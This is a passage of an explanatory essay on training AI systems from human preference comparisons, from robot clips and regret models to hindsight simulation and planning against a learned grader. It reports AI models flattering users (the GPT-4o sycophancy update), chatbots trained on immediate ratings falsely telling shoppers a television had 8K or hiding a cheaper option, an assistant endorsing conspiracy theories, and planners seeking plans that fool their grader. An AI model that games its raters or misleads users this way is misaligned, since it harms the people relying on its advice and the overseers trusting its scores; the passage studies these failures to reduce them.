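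They tried eight simulated robotics tasks, with clips of 1.5 seconds, and seven Atari games, with clips of about 1.7 seconds. Contractors read a short description of the task, then picked the better clip, declared a tie or clicked "can't tell". Each answer took three to five seconds on average. The researchers used 700 answers for each robotics task and 5,500 for each game, which covered less than 1% of what the machine did.

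Raters compared whole clips and didn't score individual steps. The reward model gave each step a number, added up the numbers for each clip and used the two totals as the utilities in the Bradley–Terry rule. The researchers also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, so a clip whose total is 2 higher has an 84% chance of being preferred instead of 88%. The totals aren't discounted, so every step counts equally. Given enough answers, the model can learn which steps led raters to prefer a clip, provided that a sum can represent their preferences.

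The researchers discarded the "can't tell" answers. The reward model still gave every clip a total reward, so it ranked even the clips that a rater had been unable to compare.

On the robotics tasks, machines trained on 700 answers nearly matched machines trained on the true reward. Results on the games were mixed. In Qbert, a machine trained on human answers never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, human answers worked better than the game's own score, because a machine exploring at random rarely overtakes another car, and the raters rewarded any progress towards doing so.

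The researchers then trained a simulated robot called Hopper to do backflips, for which there is no obvious formula. They gave the feedback themselves, making 900 comparisons in less than an hour, and the robot learned to flip, land upright and flip again. People judge a backflip as a sequence, because a still picture of an upside-down robot doesn't show whether it will land on its foot or its head.

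Christiano and colleagues kept the clips short to make the best use of the raters' time. Longer clips gave them more information per clip but less per frame. Raters needed a moment to understand even the shortest clips, but beyond a certain length, their time rose roughly in proportion to the length of the clip. The researchers tried to use the shortest clips in that range. This choice was sensible, but it did not take into account how far ahead people's preferences reach.

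### Judging what happens or judging the decisions

The instructions for the robotics tasks told contractors to choose the clip in which better things happened, and to "only decide on events you actually witness in the clip". This instruction is harder to follow than it looks. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes two clips of a car moving fast near a brick wall. In one, the car is heading straight for the wall when the clip ends. In the other, the car escapes an imminent crash with only a scrape. The scrape is the only bad event on screen, so a rater who follows the instruction should choose the car that is about to crash.

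The summing rule above makes the same choice. It assumes that people compare the *partial return* of each clip, which is the sum of the rewards inside it:

$$\text{partial return} = \sum_t r_t$$

Knox and colleagues propose that people instead compare each clip's *regret*, meaning how much worse its actions are than the best ones available. If luck plays no part, the regret of a clip is

$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big)$$

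V*(s) is the highest return anyone could get from situation s onwards. A clip in which every action is the best available has a regret of zero. Both models use the same logistic rule, but the regret model gives the clip with less regret a higher probability of being preferred.

To see how they can disagree, suppose a delivery van has to cross a grid. Each move costs 1, entering a square with a coin earns 1, and reaching the destination earns 50 and ends the trip. The van starts four moves away, so the best possible return is 50 − 4 = 46. Each clip shows two moves:

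| Clip | Partial return | Best return from where it ends | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| The van drives away from the destination and ends on a coin | −1 + 0 = −1 | 50 − 6 = 44 | 46 − (−1 + 44) = 3 |
| The van drives towards the destination | −1 − 1 = −2 | 50 − 2 = 48 | 46 − (−2 + 48) = 0 |

The partial-return model predicts that 73% of people will choose the clip with the coin, while the regret model predicts that 95% will choose the other clip.

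The law graduate's evening has the same structure. Suppose one clip shows her signing the orchestra's contract and quarrelling with her parents, and the other shows her declining and having a quiet dinner. The quarrel lowers her utility by 1, so the clip of her declining has the higher partial return. But signing leads to a future with an expected utility of 8.6, or 7.6 after subtracting the quarrel, and declining leads to one worth 7. Declining has a regret of 0.6 and signing has none. The partial-return model gives signing a 27% chance of being chosen, and the regret model gives it 65%.

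### Which model fits people better

Knox and colleagues tested both models on people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Participants first learned the rules of a delivery game like the one above, with rewards expressed in dollars, and played it. Each then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, including anyone who preferred driving into a sheep to avoiding it, the researchers had 1,812 answers from 50 people.

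The regret model predicted the answers better than partial return did, but neither predicted individual answers well. The regret model's average penalty, calculated as in reward model training, was 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. A model would get a penalty of about 0.57 by giving the person's choice a probability of 57% every time. The equivalent probability is 54% for partial return and 50% for guessing. Better evidence against partial return comes from pairs of clips whose partial returns differed by the same amount. Among these pairs, people still tended to prefer the clip that improved the van's prospects more.

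The regret model also learned from fewer answers. When the researchers split the data into sets of about 18 to 91 answers, it produced near-optimal driving more often than the partial return model. With much larger sets, both models did so every time. The comparison gave partial return an advantage, because the researchers had collected a second batch of answers to help it. Without that batch, it led to worse driving than choosing moves at random.

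These participants judged a van by rules they had just been taught, so the study shows how people compare clips when they already know the goal. It can't show how they would compare fragments of their own lives, where they might not know what counts as a good ending.

People can also switch between the two ways of judging. In another experiment reported in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, one group saw each clip's partial return and another saw its regret. Nobody told them to use the number, but each group's answers became more consistent with the number it saw. In a smaller test with nine people per group, asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved answers slightly but significantly towards partial return. Asking which path reflected better decision-making had no significant effect, possibly because people already judge clips largely that way.

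### What a clip reveals about a longer future

If people judge clips by regret, each answer depends partly on a forecast. A rater can prefer the clip of the graduate signing with the orchestra only if she has some idea of where jobs at orchestras and law firms lead. If she thinks the orchestra will probably fold, she may choose the other clip, even if she ranks the lives exactly as the graduate does. Training a reward model on her answer as if it showed only her preference would build her forecast into the reward.

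Forecasting is easy in the delivery game because the destination is on the screen, but it is much harder in Russell's example of the two Go positions. The regret model assumes that people can recognize good and bad decisions. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this is less true where people lack expertise, and very few people are experts on how a stranger's career will turn out.

If people judge clips by partial return, their answers contain no forecast, but they also leave out some information about the reward. Adding the same constant to the reward for every step changes the partial returns of two equally long clips by the same amount, so people's answers stay the same, but the best behaviour may change completely. If the van received a reward of 1 for each move instead of −1, its best behaviour would be to drive around forever and never arrive.

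This matters for lives because they vary in length. Suppose the graduate compares many pairs of single years, and a machine calculates that a year in the orchestra is worth 2 more than a year at the firm. Values of 7 and 5 fit her answers exactly as well as 1 and −1. If a year at the firm is worth 5, an extra year there makes her life better, but if it is worth −1, an extra year makes her life worse. Comparisons between single years can't show which values are right, however many she makes.

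Partial return can also miss how people feel about risk. Knox and colleagues describe a choice between a safe option worth 0 and a gamble with equal chances of losing 10 and winning a prize. A rater who sees only the results and always picks the higher reward will rank winning above the safe option and the safe option above losing. She gives the same answers whether the prize is 9 or 11, even though the gamble beats the safe option on average only when the prize is 11.

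The two models agree if both trajectories start from the same situation, run to the end and involve no luck, because there is then nothing left to forecast. Russell's films start from the same present and run to the end of a life, so they remove most of the ambiguity that comes from cutting trajectories into clips.

Luck can still make the models differ. Suppose the graduate signs when the orchestra has an 80% chance of thriving, and it folds. The film shows a life with a utility of 3, compared with 7 for the law life. A viewer who judges outcomes will prefer the law film, but a viewer who judges decisions may prefer the orchestra film, because signing was the right choice at the time. Russell's definition requires the first viewer's judgment, because it concerns which life she would rather have, not which choice she admires. So the wording of the question would matter even if the films were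 complete.

### When the rater has done the looking ahead

Developers usually fit reward models as if people judged by partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, worked out what happens if people actually judge by regret. The fitted model then approximates the *optimal advantage*:

$$A^*(s, a) = Q^*(s, a) - V^*(s)$$

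Q*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in situation s and acting as well as possible afterwards. The best action has an advantage of zero, and every other action has a negative one. For the graduate, signing has an advantage of 0 and declining has an advantage of −0.6.

A machine that wrongly uses these numbers as rewards will still act well if they are exact. The highest total it can get is zero, which it gets by taking the best action at every step. It doesn't need to plan, because the rater already took the future into account when answering.

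Estimates learned from real data contain errors, which can do harm. A machine may never finish its task if it can keep repeating a loop with a positive total reward, and it may finish too readily if every loop has a negative total. Knox and colleagues ran 1,080 tests in small grid worlds with simulated answers. Treating the advantage as a reward changed the machine's performance in only 75 tests, and in 73 of these the loop totals correctly predicted whether it would do better or worse.

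This result helps explain why developers using RLHF typically train a chat assistant to maximise the score of its next reply and ignore the rest of the conversation, which amounts to a discount factor of zero. This makes sense if the score is an advantage, because a reply with bad later consequences should already have a low score, but it is hard to justify if the score is a reward for one step of a longer interaction.

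But this defence of the standard method relies on the rater's foresight, and a stranger comparing two answers to the graduate's question has very little. If the rater picks the worse advice, a machine that optimizes only for the score won't correct the mistake.

### Comparing whole conversations

Raters have to predict less when they can see more of what happens. In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Shani and colleagues (2024) trained language models on preferences between two complete conversations that began the same way.

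They argue that rating each reply separately can teach the wrong lesson. A chatbot should usually answer a question directly, but if it lacks information, it may do better to ask for details. A rater can't tell which reply was better without seeing how the user responded and what the chatbot did next. Similarly, a car dealer's very high price may look like a mistake until the rest of the negotiation shows that it led to a better sale.

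Their main algorithm, *Multi-turn Preference Optimization*, doesn't assume that every conversation has a score. It starts from a function that gives the probability that one finished conversation would beat another. Leaving out a term that keeps the trained model close to its starting point, the value of giving reply y at point x in a conversation is

$$Q(x, y) = \mathbb{E}\big[P(\text{finished conversation} \succ \text{rival's conversation}) \mid x, y\big]$$

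Suppose asking the graduate a question leads to conversations that beat the rival's 70% of the time, while advising her at once leads to ones that win 40% of the time. The algorithm then makes the question more likely. The rival's conversation starts from the beginning, so the algorithm also compares against conversations that would never have reached this point.

The algorithm searches for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy. Such a policy exists even when preferences are circular. If conversations in style A usually beat B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A by the same margin, using each style a third of the time breaks even against all of them. This is an advantage over the Bradley–Terry rule, which can't represent circular preferences because it gives each conversation a single score. The solution is harder to apply to careers, because a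 person usually can't divide one life equally among three of them.

For one experiment, the researchers built Education Dialogue, in which one language model teaches another a randomly chosen topic. In comparisons using 1,000 conversations each, methods that learned from whole conversations produced better lessons than methods that learned from single replies. In a second experiment, a simulated car dealer tried to sell at the highest price. The algorithm learned only from judgments of which of two negotiations was better, yet did as well as ordinary reinforcement learning that used the sale prices.

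Gemini, Google's language model, judged the lessons against written criteria for effective teaching. No person judged them, despite the words "human feedback" in the paper's title. The student was also a language model, so the experiment doesn't show that any person learned from the lessons. It does show that training on whole conversations can work when a consistent judge is available.

Other methods adapt *direct preference optimisation*, which adjusts a language model to make preferred outputs more likely without first fitting a separate reward model. The survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) lists several versions that learn from a whole sequence of exchanges. A 2026 revision of *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* reports that, as far as its authors know, developers do not yet widely train on preferences over such sequences.

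### Simulating how the conversation continues

A developer can also score a single reply by predicting where it leads. *CollabLLM* (2025) does this by simulating several ways the conversation might continue after the reply, scoring each complete conversation and taking the average:

$$\text{score}(\text{reply}) = \mathbb{E}_{f}\big[R^*(\text{conversation so far} + f \mid g)\big]$$

Here f is a simulated continuation after the reply, g is the user's goal, and R* is a score for the whole conversation.

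Suppose the graduate asks an assistant to write her letter to the orchestra. The assistant could write an acceptance at once, or first ask whether she has thought of requesting another week. Three simulated continuations of the acceptance might score 5, 4 and 6, and three of the question might score 8, 7 and 3. The averages are 5 and 6, so training favours the question, even though one of its continuations went badly. A rater who saw only the two replies might well prefer the finished letter.

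In this method, a simulator makes the forecast instead of the rater. The forecast is easier to inspect because a developer can read the simulated conversations that the score is based on. In a study with 201 people, *CollabLLM* increased users' satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time they spent by 10.4%, so the simulated users were realistic enough to improve conversations with real ones. But the score covers only the conversation, so an assistant could score well by helping the graduate write an excellent letter quickly, even if she ends up in a career she regrets.

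### Learning what different people value in a trajectory

A single score also hides why someone prefers a trajectory. Two papers from 2026 try to learn a separate reward for each of several human values, as well as how much weight each person gives them. In Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, the algorithm asks two kinds of question about a pair of trajectories. It asks which one agrees better with a particular value, such as security, and which one the respondent prefers overall. If a trajectory has rewards R for the values and a person gives them weights W, its value to that person is

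$$\sum_t W \cdot R(s_t, a_t)$$

In the earlier example, the law life scored 8 for security and 2 for music, and the orchestra life scored 4 and 9. Someone who gives security a weight of 0.8 and music 0.2 values law at 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 2 = 6.8 and the orchestra at 5. Someone who gives security 0.3 and music 0.7 values law at 3.8 and the orchestra at 7.5. They agree that the law life is more secure and disagree only about how much security matters.

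The algorithm assumes that people nearly agree about what each value means, then groups respondents who weight the values similarly and trains a policy for each group. It is designed to predict each member's preferences accurately while keeping the groups distinct. This needs far fewer models than Russell's approach of one per person, but someone whose weights are unusual for her group will get worse advice.

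Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, learn from demonstrations as well as comparisons. Their two test cases are about firefighters and about choosing routes through a road network modelled on Shanghai's. The route choices are hard to interpret because the values are correlated. If the fastest road is usually also the cheapest, watching a driver take it doesn't show whether she cares about time or money. Careers have the same problem, since secure jobs are often well paid.

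In both papers, the preferences come from simulated agents, so the experiments can test whether the algorithms recover weights of the kind they assume, but not whether real people have such weights. Fixed weights are a strong assumption because they give everyone an exact exchange rate between security and music. The model therefore cannot represent the graduate who cannot compare the two lives. The sum over steps also cannot capture her wish for continuity unless the state records her earlier career.

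### From a conversation to sixty years

The longest trajectory in any of this training is about one whole conversation. A half-hour conversation is about one millionth of sixty years. Sixty years contain roughly 1.1 billion clips of the length that the Atari raters watched.

Showing people longer clips would soon become impossible. The contractors in the 2017 experiment took three to five seconds to compare two clips of about a second and a half. At that rate, comparing two sixty-year films would take between one and two centuries. Anyone who wants people to compare lives must therefore drastically condense the record of each life and decide what to leave out.

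The conversations also end too early. Someone who reads two conversations about the orchestra's offer in full can tell which assistant asked better questions and which left the graduate calmer, but not whether the orchestra survived.

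## Rating an AI's advice after a simulated outcome

A rater could judge the advice much better if she knew what happened to the orchestra. Finding out might take ten years, but a computer can simulate what follows from the advice and show her the result before she answers. This simulation is a kind of *preview*, meaning any description, film or simulation that lets a person judge a future before living it. Such simulations are probably the closest thing to Russell's films that anyone has used to train a machine, although the simulated futures so far have been about things like televisions and dishwashers.

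### The update that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it agreed with people and praised them without good reason. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's instructions on the night of 27 April and began withdrawing the update the next day.

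The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably contributed because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It called this an early assessment, and its account includes no experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings.

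We can be more confident about why OpenAI released the update. A few users had tried it and seemed to like it. OpenAI's own tests also looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company launched it anyway because users had responded well. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction heavy weight, but didn't say how it would measure this. Fortune (2025) reported that experts saw no easy fix and thought a full solution would require bigger changes to how developers train these models.

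If the law graduate's assistant tells her that the orchestra is certain to thrive, she may well give the answer a thumbs-up that evening. The developer then has her rating, but nobody will know for years whether the assistant was right.

### Why a longer visit can mean a worse one

A user who gives a thumbs-up is at least expressing an opinion. Many online platforms learn mainly from what people keep watching or reading, which can be misleading even when a platform's operators only want to make users happy. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares such a platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The guest may love chips and want more, or she may hope the host will move the bowl away.

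Their model divides a user into an impulsive self, "system 1", and a considered self, "system 2", and treats the second self's preferences as the person's real ones. After each item, system 1 wants another with probability p, in which case she continues whatever system 2 thinks. Otherwise system 2 decides. System 2 gets an average value of v from each item until it has had enough, and after each item it still wants more with probability q. Each item also costs her W, the value of what she could be doing instead. If she visits the platform at all, the expected number of items and the expected net benefit to system 2 are

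$$\text{items} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

$$\text{benefit} = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

The first term in each formula covers the items she wanted, and the second covers those she went on to consume after she'd had enough. Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.9:

| Chance that system 1 wants another (p) | Expected items | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
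| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |

If p rises above about 0.91, the visit is no longer worth making and she stops coming. A platform that made its content steadily harder to put down would see her visits get longer until she suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the platform can change only p, the value of p that produces the longest visits gives her zero benefit.

Better content can lengthen visits by the same amount. With p at 0 and q at about 0.947, she also consumes 19 items, but her benefit is 19 instead of 1. The platform can't tell from the length of the visit which of these has happened. It also can't safely assume that moreish content is bad for her, because content that appeals to system 1 may also be more valuable to system 2. In that case, making the content more moreish can increase both engagement and benefit, up to a point.

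Showing people what happens next mainly corrects wrong expectations. It would help someone who presses thumbs-up for false good news, because she expects the wrong future. It would do less for the guest at the party, who knows what chips are like and eats them on impulse. The graduate could turn down the orchestra for either kind of reason, because her parents were in the next room or because gloomy articles about arts funding had skewed her expectations.

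### Buying a television with and without hindsight

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) start from the fact that the value of advice depends on what happens when someone acts on it. A person who rates the advice before acting on it has to predict the outcome, and the assistant's answer influences her prediction. Training on her ratings therefore rewards the assistant for raising her expectations, whether or not it improves her results. This is worse than a rater merely having poor foresight, because training can teach the assistant to make her predictions less accurate.

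Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation adds a step to RLHF by simulating the outcome of an interaction before anyone evaluates it. A customer talks to a chatbot and then decides what to buy, if anything. A language model acting as a *world model* simulates what happens next, such as whether the product has the feature she needed. An evaluator, either a person or another language model, then compares two such interactions knowing the simulated outcome of each, and the chatbot trains on these comparisons as in ordinary RLHF. Unlike *CollabLLM*, which simulates the rest of a conversation, this method simulates what happens after the conversation ends.

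In one of their examples, a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and wants the cheapest one that has it. The chatbot can see these details, but she can't:

| Television | Price | Resolution |
|---|---|---|
| A | $1,860 | 8K |
| B | $1,010 | Not specified |
| C | $1,438 | 8K |

A chatbot trained on immediate feedback told her that B had 8K resolution, so she bought B. One trained with hindsight told her that C was the cheapest 8K set, so she bought C.

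Suppose an evaluator has to choose between these two conversations during training. If she judges them immediately, she prefers the first, because the chatbot seems to have found her an 8K television for $428 less. Training then makes the false claim more common. With hindsight simulation, she learns before judging that television B has arrived and isn't 8K, while television C is. She now prefers the second conversation, so training makes the honest answer more common.

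Liang and colleagues also calculate how much the customer really benefits, which they call *true utility*. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying something that lacks the required feature scores −1. Any other purchase scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price she paid. Television C therefore scores 1, A scores 1,438/1,860 = 0.77, and B scores −1 if we count it as lacking 8K.

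### What the buyer never finds out

The method has two versions. With *partial hindsight*, the evaluator gets limited information about the outcome, much as a buyer learns about the television she bought but not the others she considered. With *oracle hindsight*, the evaluator gets complete information, including how the alternatives would have turned out.

Partial hindsight still allows a subtler kind of deception, as Liang and colleagues show with a customer who needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. One suitable model cost $950 and another $770. A chatbot trained with partial hindsight told her that the $950 model was the only suitable one, so she bought it. Her true utility was 770/950 = 0.81. The racks adjusted as promised, and using the machine would not show her that she had overpaid by $180.

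A person's hindsight about her own life is also partial. The graduate who joins the orchestra will learn a great deal about that life but never see the one she would have had as a lawyer. Russell's thought experiment requires something closer to oracle hindsight, because the viewer watches both films.

### How far ahead the evaluator has to see

Liang and colleagues prove that seeing more of the future brings an evaluator's answers closer to those she would give if she saw all of it. Let ΔR be the difference in return between two complete futures. If she sees N steps of each after the conversation, the probability that she prefers the first lies in the range

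$$\sigma\!\left(\beta\left(\Delta R \pm \frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}\right)\right)$$

Here σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry rule, β measures how consistently she chooses the better future, γ is the discount factor, and each step's reward lies between r_min and r_max. The term after ± is the largest effect the unseen steps could have.

Suppose each reward is between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.9. The unseen steps could then change the total discounted reward by up to 5.3 if she sees five steps, 1.1 if she sees 20, and 0.13 if she sees 40. If γ is 0.99, they could still change it by up to 66 after 40 steps. That figure assumes an endless future, so it overstates the problem for a human life, but unseen steps do matter more when later rewards are discounted less. A person who cares about her sixties nearly as much as her twenties has to see most of her life before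 the theorem is much use to her.

The theorem assumes that the return is a discounted sum of bounded rewards, that the person's preferences stay fixed, and that the evaluator chooses according to the logistic rule. It applies only to futures the evaluator actually observes, so it does not cover errors in a simulation.

For simulated futures, Liang and colleagues argue instead that developers can keep the conversation out of the world model's input. The simulation may still be wrong, but the chatbot's wording can't influence the error, so the chatbot gains nothing from describing a television as better than it is.

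This is a good argument about exaggeration, but the chatbot still influences which option the customer picks. If the world model overestimates how often orchestras survive, advice to join one will lead to good simulated outcomes and get high ratings. The chatbot can then learn to recommend orchestras too often while describing each one accurately. A system optimized heavily for approval will tend to find errors of this kind.

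### Ratings and results in the experiments

Liang and colleagues tested the method on advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses. Each case offered three options with a price and eight features. The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, small open models from 2023 and 2024. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and the evaluator and simulated the outcomes. The researchers collected 10,000 training comparisons for each task.

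They used both direct preference optimisation (DPO) and *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm that trains a chatbot to score well on a reward model. The shopping results for Llama-2-7B were:

| Training | Feedback | Satisfaction, from −1 to 1 | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
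| DPO | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Chatbots trained on immediate feedback got nearly perfect ratings, but their simulated customers would on average have done better to buy nothing. Satisfaction rose during this training while true utility fell. Training on ratings given after a simulated outcome made the average purchase worthwhile, though its true utility was only 0.18. Advice about restaurants and courses showed the same pattern.

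The researchers also tried using Llama-2-7B itself to simulate the outcomes. It was less accurate than the larger model, but true utility with PPO was still 0.12, so a simulator doesn't have to be excellent to be useful in this setting.

Some of the improvement carried over to other tasks. On a set of tests for made-up information, Llama-3-8B's average accuracy was 0.44 before this training, 0.43 after training on immediate feedback about shopping, and 0.50 after training with hindsight.

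Two hundred people then tried the shopping chatbots. Each had an assigned requirement, such as 8K resolution, and could ask about features and prices before deciding whether to buy. They rated the chatbot before and after learning the outcome. Buyers could return the item, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained with partial hindsight |
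|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome, from 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, from 1 to 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The ratings in the first row are practically the same, so a developer who had only those ratings would have had no reason to choose the better chatbot. OpenAI was in a similar position with its sycophantic update, although a few testers were uneasy about it.

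These people only tested the finished chatbots, which had learned from a language model's judgments. To check those judgments, Liang and colleagues showed each of ten training scenarios to 30 people and asked which of two shops they preferred. The majority agreed with the language model in all ten. This is encouraging, but a model that agreed with the majority only 75% of the time would still match it in all ten about 6% of the time. Majority votes also hide disagreements between individuals, which matter more when people are choosing a career than when they are choosing a television.

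### From televisions to careers

The experiments are good evidence that immediate ratings can train a chatbot to mislead people and that simulated outcomes can reduce the damage. But whether a television has 8K resolution is a simple matter of fact. The researchers also assigned each customer her requirement before the conversation, and owning the wrong television wouldn't make her stop wanting 8K.

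Suppose a developer tried the same method on the graduate's question. An orchestra with good prospects may still fold, so the developer should simulate many futures rather than one and average their utilities. If the world model used the correct odds, signing would score higher than law. If it used the graduate's overly pessimistic estimate of 50%, law would score higher and the assistant would learn to recommend it, because the method relies on the world model's forecast instead of hers.

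Somebody can correct the simulator about a television by looking up its resolution. A developer could compare the simulator's career predictions with what happened to earlier musicians, but that would test its averages much better than its predictions about this graduate and this orchestra.

The developer also has to decide whether the graduate's present or future self does the rating. She gives a life in law a 6 today, but would give it a 9 after living it for a decade. Liang and colleagues assume that the user's preferences don't change, so they have no reason to distinguish between the two raters. In ordinary RLHF, only the answer has had a chance to influence the rater, but after ten years the life itself has had time to influence her too. Delaying the rating protects her from a misleading sales pitch, but it also lets everything else that changes her in those years affect the rating.

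Under Russell's definition, the judge is the graduate as she is now, who would watch the simulated decade without living through it. Hindsight simulation allows for this, since its evaluators only read about outcomes. But the world model would have to condense ten years into something she could read, and its choice of what to include could influence her judgment. This problem doesn't arise when the outcome is a single fact about screen resolution.

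Liang and colleagues acknowledge some of this. They say a simple simulation may not capture complicated causes over a long period, and the same outcome can be worth different amounts to users with different preferences and tolerance of risk. They suggest adaptive and personalised simulations but have not tested them.

### Asking people later

Liang and colleagues published the work in the *Findings* of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026. Nobody appears to have published an independent replication. An earlier version of *RLHS* emphasised the simpler remedy of delaying the human feedback. This avoids the simulator's errors, but the developer has to wait for real outcomes and find a way to measure them.

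*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the UK's AI Security Institute with 2,302 people in Britain. Of those who discussed a personal matter with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75% followed its advice, but their well-being did not improve. According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, the researchers asked about well-being straight after the conversation and again two weeks later, and 60% of people followed the advice even when the problem was severe and the recommendation was high-stakes.

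People do act on this advice, and somebody should check the results. But general well-being may be too insensitive a measure to train on. The effect of good career advice on a person's well-being could be too small to detect among everything else that happened to her in those two weeks, and the benefits might not arrive for years.

People may also fail to notice that advice has harmed them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, for signs that it might distort users' beliefs, value judgments or actions. Severe cases were rare, and fewer than one conversation in a thousand showed a severe risk of distorted beliefs. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe signs got a thumbs-up more often than usual.

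Some users regretted sending partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, and said things like "it wasn't me". Most users who acted on conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed kept believing them. Sharma and colleagues could only detect regret expressed in the same conversation, so some of these users may have changed their minds later. But any who still believed the theory would rate Claude's endorsement of it as good advice in a follow-up survey. A simulated outcome could work better than real hindsight here, because it can show the evaluator that the theory is false, if the simulator gets this right.

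Developers could also ask raters to think further ahead. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), participants viewed GPT-4o's and GPT-5's advice similarly when asked which was best overall, but preferred GPT-4o's when asked about long-term benefit. This adds almost no work, and the different answers show that the wording of the question matters. However, the raters had to guess what the long-term benefits would be, so an overconfident answer could still mislead them.

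Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI companies should offer at least one optional mode designed for users' long-term well-being. They describe a user who keeps asking whether a romantic interest really likes her and keeps hearing that the other person is probably just busy. Each answer is comforting and defensible on its own, so raters judging one answer at a time would not penalise the pattern, but weeks of such answers can stop her facing the truth.

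Anderson and colleagues propose asking willing users about regret, clarity and progress towards their goals days or weeks after a conversation. Developers could first use the answers to test models, then train on them if they prove reliable. The most direct method would compare whole trajectories and favour conversations that lead to less regret or greater clarity. They expect this to be the most expensive option, because somebody has to collect the outcomes over time. A cheaper option is to train a model to predict the eventual outcome from part of a conversation, but this again requires a reliable forecast.

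Anderson and colleagues consider the objections that such measurements would be noisy and invade people's privacy, and that an assistant optimised for well-being would be paternalistic. They answer that users should opt in, choose whether the assistant should carry out requests, think with them or challenge them, and be free to overrule it. This reasonably addresses the worry about paternalism, though they admit that defaults and labels can still steer people. It does less to reduce noise, and people who volunteer for follow-ups may differ from those who don't.

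Few studies so far follow users outside the conversation. *Tailored to you* (2026), a Google DeepMind study in which 992 people sought advice from language models over five days, notes that the effects on users' relationships and views of themselves remain largely unexamined. Even a follow-up after several weeks might be too early to show how the advice turned out, since the graduate might not have had her first concert by then.

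## Planning toward a preferred future or approving the next step

Suppose a developer had a model that predicted fairly well how the law graduate would rank any two futures. Her assistant could search through thousands of plans, predict where each one leads, and carry out the plan with the highest predicted rating. Some researchers think this would be a mistake even if the model were very good, and would instead have people judge only the assistant's next action.

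### Why the winning plan is usually overrated

A predicted rating is a plan's true value plus an error. Suppose two plans are both worth 7, and each prediction is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. The predictions are right on average, but the planner picks the plan with the higher prediction, which is 8 unless both are too low. The chosen plan's average prediction is therefore 3/4 × 8 + 1/4 × 6 = 7.5, half a point too high. With ten such plans, the chosen plan is almost always overrated by a full point.

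Real plans also differ in value. Suppose true values average 7 with a standard deviation of 1, and the errors have the same spread, with both following a bell curve:

| Plans considered | Winner's predicted rating | Winner's true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| 10 | 9.2 | 8.1 |
| 100 | 10.5 | 8.8 |
| 1,000 | 11.6 | 9.3 |

Half of the winning plan's lead over the average plan is error, so the graduate will be disappointed by how it turns out. Searching more plans still gets her a better life.

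That stops being true if a few errors are much larger than the differences between real lives. Suppose the model scores 999 of every 1,000 plans correctly, all at 10 or below, but gives the remaining one a 12 when it is worth 0. A planner that picks the highest-scoring of ten plans has a 1% chance of choosing a worthless one. With 1,000 plans the chance is 63%, and with 10,000 it is above 99.99%. The model is equally accurate in each case, so the added risk comes from considering more plans.

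A planner can correct for this by trusting surprising predictions less. With the same spread of true values, suppose a familiar plan has a predicted rating of 9 with a typical error of 0.5, and a strange one has a predicted rating of 11 with a typical error of 3. The best estimates of their true values are 7 + 2/(1 + 0.25) = 8.6 and 7 + 4/(1 + 9) = 7.4, so the familiar plan is the better choice. But the planner has to know where the model is unreliable. Russell's machine, which is uncertain about people's preferences, has the same weakness if it is confident where it should be uncertain.

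### Turner's objection

The AI researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that the design itself is at fault when an *actor* proposes plans and a *grader* scores them. An actor that aims only at high scores is searching for plans that fool the grader, because those score highest.

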